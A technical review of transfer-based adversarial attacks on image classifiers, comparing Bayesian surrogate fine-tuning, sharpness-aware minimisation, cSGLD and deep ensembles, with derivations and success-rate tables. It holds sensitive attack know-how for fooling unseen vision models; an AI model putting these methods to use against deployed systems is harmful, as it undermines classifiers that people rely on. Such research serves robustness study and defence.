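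$$\min_{\hat w}\ \max_{\|\Delta w\|_2\le\lambda}\ \bar L(\hat w+\Delta w),\qquad \lambda=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{p(0)}{c}}.$$

The worst loss in the ball is at least as high as the average loss inside it. (The paper calls it a lower bound on the objective, which is the wrong way round for a loss.)

For a small change, $\bar L(\hat w+\Delta w)\approx\bar L(\hat w)+\Delta w^{\mathsf T}g$, where $g=\nabla\bar L(\hat w)$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The worst change of length $\lambda$ points straight along that gradient:

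$$\Delta w^*=\lambda\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \bar L(\hat w+\Delta w^*)\approx\bar L(\hat w)+\lambda\|g\|_2.$$

To first order, then, fine-tuning against the worst case penalises the length of the gradient, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The original average over Gaussian noise would leave only the curvature term, because the linear term cancels.

### One update, worked through

Differentiating the penalised loss gives

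$$\nabla\big(\bar L+\lambda\|g\|_2\big)=g+\lambda\frac{Hg}{\|g\|_2}=g+H\Delta w^*,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. $H$ is far too large to store, but the method needs only its product with $\Delta w^*$, which is the rate at which the gradient changes along that direction. Li and colleagues estimate it by computing a second gradient at a nearby probe point:

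$$H\Delta w^*\approx\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\nabla\bar L(\hat w+\gamma\Delta w^*)-\nabla\bar L(\hat w)\Big).$$

They set $\gamma=0.1/\|\Delta w^*\|_2$. Because $\Delta w^*$ has length $\lambda$, the probe point is always 0.1 away from the current weights, and $1/\gamma=10\lambda$. Substituting this into the update gives

$$10\lambda\,\nabla\bar L(\text{probe})-(10\lambda-1)\,\nabla\bar L(\hat w).$$

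| $\lambda$ | Where Li and colleagues used it | Multiple of the probe gradient | Multiple of the current gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | CIFAR-10, with SWAG | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | ImageNet | 10 | −9 |
| 2 | CIFAR-10, isotropic noise only | 20 | −19 |

The loss $\tfrac12(8a^2+b^2)$, for example, curves eight times as strongly along $a$ as along $b$. At $(a,b)=(0.5,3)$ the gradient is $(4,3)$, with length 5. With $\lambda=1$, the worst change is $(0.8,0.6)$ and the probe point is $(0.58,3.06)$, where the gradient is $(4.64,3.06)$. Ten times this gradient minus nine times the current one is $(10.4,3.6)$, so the penalty multiplies the gradient by 2.6 along $a$ but by only 1.2 along $b$.

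The large multiples work only if both gradients come from the same batch of images, because then most of the batch noise cancels. If the batches were independent, the noise in the update would be $\sqrt{10^2+9^2}\approx13.5$ times the noise in a single gradient.

### The link to sharpness-aware minimisation

With $\gamma=1$, the current gradient drops out and the update is the gradient at $\hat w+\Delta w^*$. This is the step used in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method introduced in 2020 to improve accuracy on new images. SAM's radius, usually written $\rho$, corresponds to $\lambda$. Under the rule $\gamma=0.1/\lambda$, the two methods are the same at $\lambda=0.1$.

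At larger $\lambda$, the two updates differ if the curvature changes between the current weights and the edge of the ball. For the loss $w^4/4$ at $w=1$, with $\lambda=1$, the exact gradient of the penalised loss is 4. Li and colleagues' update estimates it as $10\times1.331-9=4.31$, using a nearby probe at $w=1.1$. SAM uses the gradient farther away, at $w=2$, which is 8, so it follows the first-order penalty less closely.

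Both methods need two gradient evaluations per step. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023), a study of how to train single surrogates, reports that SAM adds one forward and backward pass per iteration. The ten epochs of Bayesian fine-tuning therefore take about as much computation as 20 ordinary epochs. On ImageNet, with batches of 1,024 images, this is roughly 12,500 steps and 25,000 gradient evaluations. The attacker fine-tunes once and can reuse the surrogate for any number of images. By contrast, Adversarial Weight Tuning, by Chen and colleagues, needs no training data but adjusts the weights again for each image.

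It may seem odd that a penalty on the gradient favours flat regions, since the gradient is zero at the bottom of a steep valley too. The reason is that the extra term keeps its full length however close the weights are to the bottom. For a single weight with loss $hw^2/2$, the update gradient is $h(w+\lambda)$ for positive $w$ and $h(w-\lambda)$ for negative $w$. With learning rate $\eta$ and no momentum, the weight ends up jumping back and forth between $+a$ and $-a$, where

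$$a=\frac{\eta h\lambda}{2-\eta h}.$$

With $\eta=0.05$ and $\lambda=1$, $a$ is 0.026 when the curvature is 1 and 0.33 when it is 10. The loss at those points is 0.0003 and 0.56, so the weight can stay near the bottom of a shallow valley but not a steep one.

### The worst case is very different from the noise

The confidence region in the derivation contains almost none of the noise vectors the attack samples. At $\sigma=0.009$, the value used after fine-tuning with isotropic noise, a ResNet-50's noise vectors all have lengths close to 45.5, while the region used in fine-tuning has a radius of 1. A region containing 95% of the samples would need a radius of about 45.5. Fine-tuning against a change that large along the gradient would surely fail, since even $\lambda=2$ gives worse results than $\lambda=1$ on ImageNet.

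Along the gradient, the mismatch is reversed, because isotropic noise has a standard deviation of 0.009 in any one direction and the worst-case step of length 1 is 111 times that. Fine-tuning therefore prepares the network for a change that the attack will never sample. It can still help with random noise, because flattening the loss along its steepest directions also lowers the average loss around the centre. In the experiments, however, $\lambda$ was chosen by trial and error, not with the formula linking it to $\sigma$.

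### Measured gains from fine-tuning with isotropic noise

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of 4/255, fine-tuning raised I-FGSM's average success rate from 57.36% with noise alone to 78.98%. The gain was at least 17 points against each of the six targets and largest against VGG-19, where success rose from 52.30% to 78.80%. FGSM gained about half as much on average, rising from 36.22% to 47.00%.

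The table gives Li and colleagues' ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 surrogate at 8/255, averaged over ten runs. Both columns for each attack use isotropic weight noise, without SWAG.

| Target | I-FGSM, noise only | I-FGSM, fine-tuned | FGSM, noise only | FGSM, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 66.70% | 93.48% | 49.94% | 70.28% |
| ResNet-152 | 55.62% | 90.16% | 40.14% | 58.80% |
| Inception v3 | 31.04% | 51.02% | 33.82% | 47.04% |
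| DenseNet-121 | 63.50% | 90.00% | 49.86% | 70.76% |
| MobileNet v2 | 64.84% | 89.98% | 51.16% | 70.74% |
| SENet-154 | 38.26% | 75.88% | 28.04% | 41.36% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 49.26% | 86.48% | 37.26% | 52.06% |
| WRN-101 | 52.44% | 86.92% | 37.98% | 55.06% |
| PNASNet | 27.04% | 62.86% | 24.92% | 36.18% |
| MNASNet | 61.94% | 87.56% | 48.48% | 67.50% |
| Average | 51.06% | 81.43% | 40.16% | 56.98% |

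For I-FGSM, fine-tuning added 30 points to the average, more than the 23 points that noise had added to the plain attack. The gains ranged from 20 points against Inception v3 to 38 against SENet-154. All ten targets are convolutional networks, like the surrogate. Adding SWAG raised the I-FGSM average further, to 91.33%.

### How the results depend on lambda

Li and colleagues tried nine values of $\lambda$ on ImageNet, from 0 to 2. The average success rate rose with $\lambda$ and then dropped sharply when $\lambda$ became too large. They suggest that a coarse search on a logarithmic scale is enough to find a good value.

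Their later paper, which extends the method to input noise, reports a similar test with ten different targets. Without special preparation for input noise, average success rose from 47.66% at $\lambda=0$ to 51.97% at 0.2, 54.24% at 0.5 and 55.58% at 1, then fell to 51.67% at 2. Each of these nonzero values gave at least half of the best gain over $\lambda=0$.

Setting $\lambda=0$ amounts to ordinary fine-tuning, and the Bayesian objective improved on that result by at most 7.9 points. Noise around the original network averaged about 28.0% on the same ten targets, so ordinary fine-tuning and the sampling it makes possible appear to add around 20 points, far more than the objective. LGV, which saves weights during ordinary fine-tuning at a high learning rate, averaged 45.20%, close to the $\lambda=0$ result.

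However, Li and colleagues retuned the other settings for each value of $\lambda$ and do not list them, so the attack may also have added noise to the input. If it did, the right baseline without fine-tuning is 45.09%, and ordinary fine-tuning added only 2.6 points.

The objective may also account for more of the 30-point gain in the table above, which came from runs without SWAG. Those runs used a learning rate 50 times lower, and ten more epochs of ordinary training at that rate would probably change a trained network very little. Repeating them with $\lambda=0$ would show how much of the gain comes from the objective.

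### Does the gain come from the centre or the samples?

The most direct test would be to attack the fine-tuned network without weight noise, but Li and colleagues tabulate no success rates for this case. Their accuracy measurements give a hint. On CIFAR-10, with $\sigma=0.009$, fine-tuning raised the test accuracy of the worst of 100 noisy copies by 1.32 points, from 90.59% to 91.91%. It raised the accuracy of the centre by 0.97 points, from 91.68% to 92.65%. Most of the improvement in the worst copy therefore came with a better centre, and only 0.35 points came from a smaller loss of accuracy under noise.

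Experiments by Gubri and colleagues give stronger evidence that a good centre can transfer well on its own. They trained single ResNet-50 surrogates from scratch and ran an iterative attack at 4/255 on each, without sampling weights. For SAM, they used a radius of 0.3, six times the usual 0.05, because larger radii transferred better. The table gives average success rates over ten targets per dataset.

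| Training of the single surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Training computation relative to SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 17.81% | 56.06% | 1 |
| SWA | 20.83% | 60.26% | 1 |
| LookSAM (extra gradient at every fifth step) | 34.92% | 77.49% | 1.2 |
| SAM | 48.75% | 85.50% | 2 |
| AGSAM (an adaptive variant of SAM) | 53.14% | 85.72% | 2 |

SAM alone added 31 points on ImageNet and 29 on CIFAR-10. Better classification accuracy does not explain these gains, because in a separate comparison using ResNet-18 on ImageNet, SAM with the large radius was less accurate (67.89%) than ordinary training (69.84%) or SAM with the usual radius (70.29%). Full training gives SAM far more time than ten epochs of fine-tuning, so these results show how much a flat centre can add, but not how much it contributes in the fine-tuned surrogate.

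Varying the weights during the attack helped a SAM surrogate much less than an ordinary one. At 4/255 on ImageNet, Ghost Networks raised the average for the ordinary surrogate by 10 points, from 17.8% to 27.8%, but for the SAM surrogate by only 4, from 48.8% to 52.8%. LGV raised the ordinary surrogate to 53.5% and the SAM surrogate to 54.7%. This difference of only 1.2 points suggests that the benefits of LGV and SAM largely overlap, although Gubri and colleagues see the two as complementary. LGV also continues training from the starting network, which could move the weights out of the flat region that SAM found.

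Random resizing still raised the SAM surrogate from 48.8% to 72.5%, a gain of 23.7 points compared with 29 for the ordinary surrogate. This suggests that when the surrogate is already at a flat point in weight space, varying the input still helps a lot, but varying the network helps much less. Isotropic Gaussian noise may behave differently from ghosts or LGV, and attacking a SAM surrogate with and without such noise would test this.

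### Adding noise to the input

In their later paper, Li and colleagues treat both the weights and the input as random. They justify the added input noise by arguing that networks may preprocess the same picture differently, and that an attack using another surrogate would have accumulated a different perturbation by the same step.

At each attack step, the extended method draws $M$ weight samples $w_j$ and $S$ input noises $e_k$ and averages the gradient over all $MS$ combinations:

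$$\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\nabla_xL(x_t+e_k,y,w_j).$$

With isotropic noise and no fine-tuning, this raised success by 17.05 points over weight noise alone, as already reported. More samples of either kind raised it further.

The input noise can also have a fitted distribution. The iterative attack produces a sequence of perturbations, much as training produces a sequence of weights, and Li and colleagues fit a SWAG-style Gaussian to that sequence. On ImageNet they multiply its covariance by 100, so the noise has ten times the fitted standard deviation. This raised the average from 45.09% to 56.39%. The fit requires no training images because the attack itself produces the sequence. FGSM takes only one step, so it has no sequence to fit and must use isotropic noise.

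### Fine-tuning for both kinds of noise

With input noise included, fine-tuning guards against the worst weight change and, for every training image, the worst input change of length $\lambda_e$. The first-order solution for image $i$ is

$$e_i^*=\lambda_e\frac{\nabla_xL(x_i,y_i,\hat w)}{\|\nabla_xL(x_i,y_i,\hat w)\|_2}.$$

Substituting both solutions into the loss gives two penalties:

$$\bar L(\hat w)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_w\bar L(\hat w)\|_2+\frac{\lambda_e}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\nabla_xL(x_i,y_i,\hat w)\|_2.$$

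The new term lowers the loss on images shifted slightly in the direction that most increases it, so the training resembles adversarial training. On ImageNet, the length of this shift, $\lambda_e$, is 1. For a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, this is a root-mean-square change of about 0.66/255 per value, far below the attack's budget of 8/255.

The update again replaces second derivatives with differences between gradients. It uses the gradient $g$ at the current weights and images, $g_w$ at the probe weights, and $g_x$ on slightly changed images. In the later paper, $\gamma$ is fixed at 0.1 on ImageNet, and the update is

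$$10g_w+10g_x-19g.$$

Each step now needs three gradient evaluations with respect to the weights instead of two. With $\gamma$ fixed, changing $\lambda$ now moves the probe point instead of changing the multiples, as it did under the earlier rule. At the published settings, both rules put the probe point 0.1 away from the current weights.

With isotropic noise on both weights and input, fine-tuning raised I-FGSM's average success rate on the ten ImageNet targets from 45.09% to 65.47%. With SWAG for the weights, the average reached 75.20%. The ablation uses the same average to show how much each penalty contributes, and a dash means that training did not converge.

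| | $\lambda_e=0$ | $\lambda_e=0.5$ | $\lambda_e=1$ | $\lambda_e=5$ | $\lambda_e=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 47.66% | 71.22% | 74.33% | 66.00% | 47.43% |
| $\lambda=0.1$ | 50.74% | 73.19% | 74.08% | 66.14% | 48.23% |
| $\lambda=0.2$ | 51.97% | 73.62% | 74.19% | 66.65% | 49.57% |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 54.24% | 73.78% | 75.60% | 67.51% | 49.09% |
| $\lambda=1$ | 55.58% | 72.81% | 75.20% | 65.84% | – |
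| $\lambda=2$ | 51.67% | 66.02% | 70.78% | – | – |

On these targets, the input penalty helps far more than the weight penalty, which adds little once the surrogate can tolerate small changes to its input. With no weight penalty, raising $\lambda_e$ from 0 to 1 adds 26.7 points. With $\lambda_e=1$, the best weight penalty adds only 1.3 points, and retuning the other settings could explain a gain that small.

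Gubri and colleagues also found a large benefit from training on slightly perturbed images. A single surrogate with slight adversarial training averaged 49.74% on ImageNet, about the same as SAM, but took four times as much computation to train as an ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, training took eight times as much computation, and the surrogate reached only 62.45%, well below SAM's 85.50%.

### What the 19-point improvement refers to

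Li and colleagues report that their extended method averages 75.20% on ImageNet, 19.14 points above the 56.06% of their earlier method. This gain cannot be added to the earlier paper's 91.33%, which was measured on different targets. The surrogate is again a ResNet-50, attacked for 50 steps at 8/255.

| Target | Earlier method | Extended method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 97.10% | 99.12% |
| Inception v3 | 84.34% | 95.64% |
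| ResNet-152 | 96.16% | 99.12% |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.82% | 99.66% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 52.82% | 64.28% |
| ViT-B | 24.04% | 58.20% |
| DeiT-B | 17.88% | 51.66% |
| Swin-B | 24.84% | 49.26% |
| BEiT-B | 33.60% | 73.98% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 31.04% | 61.04% |
| Average | 56.06% | 75.20% |

The average gain is only 4.3 points on the first four architectures, which both papers use, because the earlier method leaves little room for improvement there. It is 29.0 points on the other six. On CIFAR-10, where all targets are convolutional networks, the gain is also small, from 83.44% to 85.52%.

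Without fine-tuning, weight noise with fitted input noise averaged 56.39%, about the same as the earlier method with fine-tuning. The earlier method did better on all five convolutional targets but worse on the four transformers and the MLP-Mixer.

The earlier method also changes only the network, whereas simpler attacks can vary the input. When Li and colleagues added random resizing to both methods, the earlier one rose to 70.19% and the extended one to 78.73%, reducing the gap from 19.1 points to 8.5.

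## For the same compute, is it better to sample weights or to train more networks?

Sampling is usually better when the attacker has enough compute for only one or two training runs. Against another ResNet-50, Gubri and colleagues got a success rate of 90.77% from a single cSGLD run of 225 epochs. Two independently trained networks took 260 epochs and reached 74.25%. With more compute, five independently trained networks did slightly better than the cSGLD run, and 15 reached 98.28%.

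The answer depends on whether the attacker can download pretrained networks, because an ensemble of those needs no further training. It also depends on what counts as sampling. Adding noise to the weights of one ordinary network works about as well as a plain ensemble of four architectures, while the much larger advantage of Bayesian surrogates comes mostly from fine-tuning.

### Training, preparing samples and attacking

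The attacker needs compute to train networks, prepare each weight sample, and calculate the attack's gradients. One epoch of ResNet-50 training, a forward and backward pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, is a convenient unit for all three. The table gives the compute used for training.

| Surrogate | Epochs if the attacker has one pretrained network | Epochs from scratch |
|---|---|---|
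| Noise on fixed weights | 0 | 130 |
| SWAG | 10 | 140 |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 10, at about two gradients per step (equal to 20) | 150 |
| cSGLD | 225 | 225 |
| Deep ensemble | 130 for each further network | 130 per network |

cSGLD starts from random weights, so a pretrained network doesn't shorten it. The noise it adds during sampling increases the computation of an epoch by only 0.015%. On their server, Gubri and colleagues needed 136 hours for the whole run, or about 36 minutes per epoch. At that speed, an independent network takes 79 hours and SWAG's ten extra epochs take six.

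Unlike independently trained networks, sampled networks need their batch-normalisation statistics refreshed. For 50 samples, this takes the equivalent of five forward passes over the training set. A backward pass needs roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so the refresh is equivalent to about 1.7 training epochs, a small addition to SWAG's ten.

Training usually takes most of the compute, unless the attacker starts from downloaded weights or attacks a very large number of images. With one gradient per step, a 50-step attack on 5,000 images takes 250,000 gradients, or a fifth of an epoch. An attack that averages 25 gradients per step, like the extended method with weight and input noise, takes about five epochs for the same images. Training one independent network takes as much compute as 50-step attacks on 3.3 million images at one gradient per step.

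### How many independent networks is a sampled surrogate worth?

Gubri and colleagues measure this with the transferability deep ensemble equivalent (T-DEE), the number of independently trained networks needed to match a method's success rate. If $n$ networks have a success rate of $s_n$ and $n+1$ networks have $s_{n+1}$, a method whose success rate $s$ lies between them has

$$\text{T-DEE}=n+\frac{s-s_n}{s_{n+1}-s_n}.$$

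The main test used I-FGSM, with the change to each pixel capped at 4/255, and ResNet-50s as both surrogates and target. Every attack in the table used 50 gradients per image, so only the training differs.

| Surrogate | Training epochs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 130 | 57.79% |
| cSGLD, 15 samples | 225 | 90.77% |
| 2 networks | 260 | 74.25% |
| 5 networks | 650 | 92.81% |
| 15 networks | 1,950 | 98.28% |

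cSGLD had a T-DEE of 4.34. Multiplying that by the training needed for one network and dividing by the training needed for cSGLD gives the compute ratio:

$$\frac{4.34\times130}{225}=2.51.$$

So a deep ensemble needed about two and a half times as much training compute to do equally well. On ImageNet, the T-DEE ranged from 4.34 to 5.98 and the training compute ratio from 2.51 to 3.46 across I-FGSM, FGSM and two other attacks, with either limit on the image change.

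A shorter cSGLD run had a similar ratio. With three cycles, or 135 epochs, it reached 78.71%. A straight line between the results for two and five networks puts that at about 2.7 networks, for a ratio of 2.6. (The line probably overstates both numbers slightly, because success rises more steeply for the first networks than for later ones.)

The ratio depends on how long the ensemble's networks are trained. Gubri and colleagues downloaded their 15 ResNet-50s from earlier research, which had trained each network for 130 epochs. ResNet-50 is also commonly trained for 90 epochs, and if attacks from those networks transferred equally well, the ratio would fall to 1.74. With the 130-epoch schedule, it would fall to 1.93 for an attacker who already has one pretrained network, because an ensemble can include that network and cSGLD can't use it.

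cSGLD's T-DEE also depends on which networks it is compared with. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same attack and budget, a single ResNet-50 trained for 135 epochs reached only 47.81%, ten points below the single network in the table. cSGLD would have had a higher T-DEE if compared with networks like that one.

On CIFAR-10, a cSGLD run and an independent network both take 300 epochs, so the compute ratio equals the T-DEE. When the budget capped the change to each pixel, the ratio was 3.76 for I-FGSM, 2.88 for I-FGSM with momentum, and 8.72 for FGSM. The FGSM comparison slightly favors cSGLD, because the attack averaged gradients over 30 cSGLD samples but over at most 15 independent networks. When the budget limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, even 15 independent networks usually did worse than cSGLD, but vanishing gradients in the independent networks probably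 explain much of this.

T-DEE also exaggerates differences between strong surrogates. In the table, one percentage point corresponds to 0.06 networks when going from one network to two, but to about 1.8 networks when going from five to 15. T-DEE has no clear meaning if larger ensembles don't do better. On MNIST, for example, FGSM with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length succeeded 8.62% of the time with one network and 7.52% with 15.

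### Two totals for the same saving

Gubri and colleagues write in their published abstract that cSGLD can reach 94% success while cutting training computation from 11.6 to 2.4 exaflops (an exaflop here means $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). Gubri's doctoral thesis, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples* (2023), includes the same experiments. Its abstract repeats those totals, but the relevant chapter gives 5.92 and 2.36 exaflops.

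The two totals for the deep ensemble seem to count different things. The cSGLD run takes 2.36 exaflops for 225 epochs, or 0.0105 per epoch. At that rate, 5.92 exaflops is enough for 564 epochs, or 4.34 networks at 130 epochs each, which is the size of the ensemble that matches cSGLD under the per-pixel cap.

The 94% success rate comes from a different test, which limited the Euclidean length of the change. cSGLD reached 94.41% there, with a T-DEE of 4.91. Multiplying 4.91 by the 2.36 exaflops of a full cSGLD run gives 11.6 exaflops, so the abstract's total appears to be based on 225 epochs for each independent network instead of 130. With 130 epochs, the total is 6.7 exaflops, and the saving is a factor of 2.8 rather than 4.9.

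Training times support this reading. An earlier version of the abstract reported the same saving as 136 hours instead of 387. At 36 minutes per epoch, 387 hours is 640 epochs, or 4.9 networks at 130 epochs each.

All of these totals are probably too low, because they work out to 8.2 billion operations per training image, which is about what ResNet-50 needs for a forward pass alone. Including the backward pass would roughly triple the totals but leave their ratios unchanged.

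### Six training methods at increasing compute

Gubri and colleagues also plotted success against training compute as they added samples one at a time for six methods: deep ensembles, cSGLD, SWAG, variational inference, snapshot ensembles and fast geometric ensembling. Where the method allowed it, they continued training up to the compute needed to train three independent networks on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

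The methods divide their compute very differently between the first sample and later ones. The table shows how much training each further sample takes.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | None after fitting | None after fitting |
| Variational inference | None after fitting | None after fitting |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
| cSGLD | 15 epochs on average | 10 epochs on average |
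| Snapshot ensemble | 45 epochs | 40 epochs |
| Deep ensemble | 130 epochs | 300 epochs |

On CIFAR-10, extra samples from a single run eventually stopped producing reliable gains. Gubri and colleagues place this point at about six cycles for cSGLD, seven networks for snapshot ensembles, 35 for fast geometric ensembling and 17 samples for SWAG. All four methods had used almost the same amount of training by then. Six cSGLD cycles take 300 epochs, seven snapshots take 280, and 35 networks from fast geometric ensembling take 300 including the initial training. SWAG's samples also come from a run of 300 epochs.

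So each method got most of the benefit of a run in about the time it takes to train one ordinary network. Gubri and colleagues suspect that samples drawn after that point are too strongly correlated to help, and suggest combining several runs. An attacker with twice the compute would probably do better to start a second cSGLD run than to extend the first, although the paper doesn't test this.

Small differences between the curves mean little, because each curve comes from one attack on 5,000 images. At a success rate of 90%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and a different training run could change the result by more than that.

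The ranking of the methods also depended on the dataset. SWAG and fast geometric ensembling, which stay near one solution, did well on CIFAR-10 but fell behind on ImageNet. Gubri and colleagues suggest that low-loss regions on ImageNet may be less well connected and differ more from each other.

The other possible cause is the lower learning rates on ImageNet, and SWAG's settings make this more plausible. Its sampling phase had a similar number of steps on both datasets, about 55,000 on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on ImageNet, but the learning rate on ImageNet was a tenth as high.

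LGV also starts from a single trained network, yet its 95.4% success rate against another ResNet-50 at 4/255 is higher than the 90.77% from the longer cSGLD run. The comparison is rough because the surrogates and test images were different, but it suggests that using one starting point isn't the main limitation on ImageNet, provided the weights move far enough from it.

### When the target has a different architecture

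T-DEE was measured above for an attacker who knows the target's architecture, but deep ensembles also help an attacker who doesn't. In the thesis, Gubri attacked DenseNet, VGG and Inception targets with one to 15 independently trained ResNet-50s. Success rose with the number of networks, even though none had the target's architecture.

Gubri and colleagues held out each of five ImageNet architectures in turn and attacked it with surrogates of the other four. They trained each architecture for 135 epochs, either as one ordinary network or with cSGLD, and averaged one gradient per architecture at each attack step. Both methods therefore used the same compute for training and for the attack.

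The third column of the table shows cSGLD samples of ResNet-50 alone, which took 135 epochs and one gradient per step.

| Target | One network for each of four architectures | cSGLD on ResNet-50 only | cSGLD on four architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 69.01% | 65.11% | 89.83% |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.00% | 61.49% | 90.86% |
| MNASNet | 82.25% | 51.81% | 95.85% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 49.71% | 31.11% | 79.40% |

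Using cSGLD on all four architectures raised success by 14 to 30 points without more training compute. The gains from weight sampling and architectural variety therefore add to each other.

The third column shows how well sampling can substitute for using different architectures. Against DenseNet-121, samples of ResNet-50 alone did as well as four ordinary networks of different architectures, with a quarter of the epochs. They were four points behind against ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, and far behind against MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0, two networks designed for mobile devices. When either mobile network was the target, the four surrogates included the other one, and an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 alone reached 60.14% against MNASNet. One surrogate related to the target can therefore help more than many samples of an unrelated one.

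cSGLD also doesn't suit every architecture. A cSGLD surrogate based on MNASNet reached 25.27% against another MNASNet, compared with 29.19% for one ordinary network trained for the same time. Gubri and colleagues took their cSGLD settings for ResNet-50 from earlier work on that architecture, so the method may need separate tuning for others.

### Where independent training wins

On CIFAR-10, the held-out test included a larger ensemble with four independent networks per architecture, which took four times as many epochs to train as cSGLD. The table gives I-FGSM results at 4/255.

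| Target | One network per architecture | cSGLD per architecture | Four networks per architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-110 | 87.02% | 96.38% | 96.50% |
| PreResNet-164 | 88.86% | 96.51% | 97.01% |
| VGG-16 | 44.99% | 49.19% | 59.80% |
| VGG-19 | 45.55% | 45.17% | 59.08% |
| WideResNet | 74.84% | 84.75% | 89.23% |
| Training epochs | 4 × 300 | 4 × 300 | 4 × 1,200 |

Four networks per architecture did best against all five targets. They beat cSGLD by at most half a point on the two PreResNets, which hardly justifies the extra training, but by 10.6 points on VGG-16 and 13.9 on VGG-19. At equal compute, cSGLD beat the ordinary networks on four targets and trailed them by 0.4 points on VGG-19.

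Tests with one surrogate architecture at a time show that the VGG networks are unusual. The next table compares only VGG-19 surrogates.

| VGG-19 surrogate | Against another VGG-19 | Against PreResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|
| One network (300 epochs) | 48.60% | 20.50% |
| cSGLD (300 epochs) | 38.72% | 67.11% |
| Four networks (1,200 epochs) | 65.64% | 32.43% |

Against a VGG-19, one ordinary network beat cSGLD, and four networks beat it by 27 points. But against a PreResNet, cSGLD had twice the success rate of four ordinary networks and used a quarter of the training. So neither method is better against every target, even when the surrogate architecture and dataset stay the same.

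Differences in training may explain this. Gubri and colleagues trained the ordinary surrogates exactly as they trained the targets, with the Adam optimiser, while cSGLD used a different optimiser and much higher learning rates. The VGG targets were also less accurate than the others, at about 84% compared with 92% to 93%. Ordinary VGG surrogates probably shared many of the same weaknesses, which would make them good surrogates for those particular VGG networks and poor ones for anything else. The advantage of independent training might disappear against a VGG target from an unknown source.

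The ImageNet experiments were closer to a real attack. The targets were public networks that other people had trained, so neither kind of surrogate had a training recipe made to match theirs.

### One Bayesian surrogate against four architectures

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a single fine-tuned ResNet-50 did far better than an ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. Their full method had an average attack success rate of 92.21% on seven ImageNet targets at 8/255. The four-architecture ensemble reached 46.58% with plain averaging and 57.52% with the variance-reduced SVRE.

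These results don't show that sampling beats an ensemble, because the method includes fine-tuning and the four networks it was compared with were not fine-tuned. The paper's other experiments include attacks from the same ResNet-50 with noise but no fine-tuning, which makes it possible to separate the effects of sampling and fine-tuning. In the table, the averages for plain ResNet-50, for noise alone and for fine-tuning without SWAG are calculated from results on the same seven targets.

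| Surrogate | Fine-tuning | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 26.83% |
| Four architectures, plain averaging | None | 46.58% |
| ResNet-50 with weight noise | None | 50.40% |
| Four architectures, SVRE | None | 57.52% |
| ResNet-50 with weight noise | 10 epochs | 83.68% |
| ResNet-50 with SWAG and weight noise | 10 epochs | 92.21% |

Without fine-tuning, adding noise to one network's weights gained 3.8 points more than adding three architectures by plain averaging, and 7.1 points less than adding the same architectures with SVRE. Both differences are small compared with the 41.8 points that fine-tuning and SWAG gained over noise alone. How much four fine-tuned networks would gain is unknown.

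The choice of targets probably helps the single ResNet-50 too. ResNet-152, ResNeXt-101, WRN-101 and SENet-154 are all residual networks, and a plain ensemble of four architectures gets only a quarter of its gradient from a ResNet. Against PNASNet, whose design is less similar to ResNet-50's, the plain ensemble reached 32.46%, while noise on ResNet-50 reached only 27.04%.

Combining the two approaches raised the average success rate only slightly. When Li and colleagues applied their method to both ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the average rose from 92.21% to 93.11% with plain averaging and to 93.69% with SVRE, which removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. There was little room for improvement because so many examples already succeeded. The largest gains with SVRE were nearly three points, against SENet-154 and PNASNet, the two hardest targets. Gains could be larger against harder targets,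 as they were when cSGLD was combined with four architectures at half the perturbation budget.

Li and colleagues report 97.14% against ResNet-50, compared with 78.71% for cSGLD, but the cSGLD figure comes from the 135-epoch run. The 225-epoch cSGLD run reached 90.77% at the same budget, which reduces the gap from 18.4 points to 6.4. In the earlier table, 97.14% would fall between the results for five and 15 independent networks, and it took only about 20 epochs' worth of fine-tuning.

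That would save a great deal of compute, but the target may have been too easy. In the main tests by Li and colleagues, the ResNet-50 target was the network their surrogate started from, so they left it out of the averages. If the same network was the target here, the 97.14% does not measure transfer to an independently trained ResNet-50. Against the other four architectures, which don't have this problem, their method beat the 135-epoch cSGLD run by 13 to 30 points.

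### How many samples are enough?

Each additional network in a deep ensemble helps less than the one before. In the ResNet-50 test, the second network added 16.5 points, the next three about 6 points each, and the last ten about half a point each. The gains shrink partly because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but each network also removes a smaller share of the remaining failures. The second network removed 39% of them, the next three about 35% each, and the last ten about 13% each.

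An attacker with limited training compute therefore gets most of the benefit from the first five networks. The benefit of adding samples from one solution should level off sooner, because those samples share more of their errors, although Li and colleagues argue for drawing as many as possible.

Averaging five weight samples per attack step gives a less noisy gradient than using one, but takes five times as many gradient computations. A fair test of averaging would hold the total number of gradients fixed, for example by comparing 50 steps of five samples with 250 steps of one. More steps alone are unlikely to help much, since Gubri and colleagues chose 50 because success had levelled off by then.

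Drawing new samples at every step, instead of reusing a stored pool, helps mainly when the attack makes more draws than the pool holds. This happens with small pools, such as the nine or 15 samples from cSGLD, or when the attack averages many samples per step. With one sample per step and a pool of 50, a 50-step attack uses every sample once, which for any single image is equivalent to 50 fresh draws from the same distribution. The only difference is that all images share the same 50 samples.

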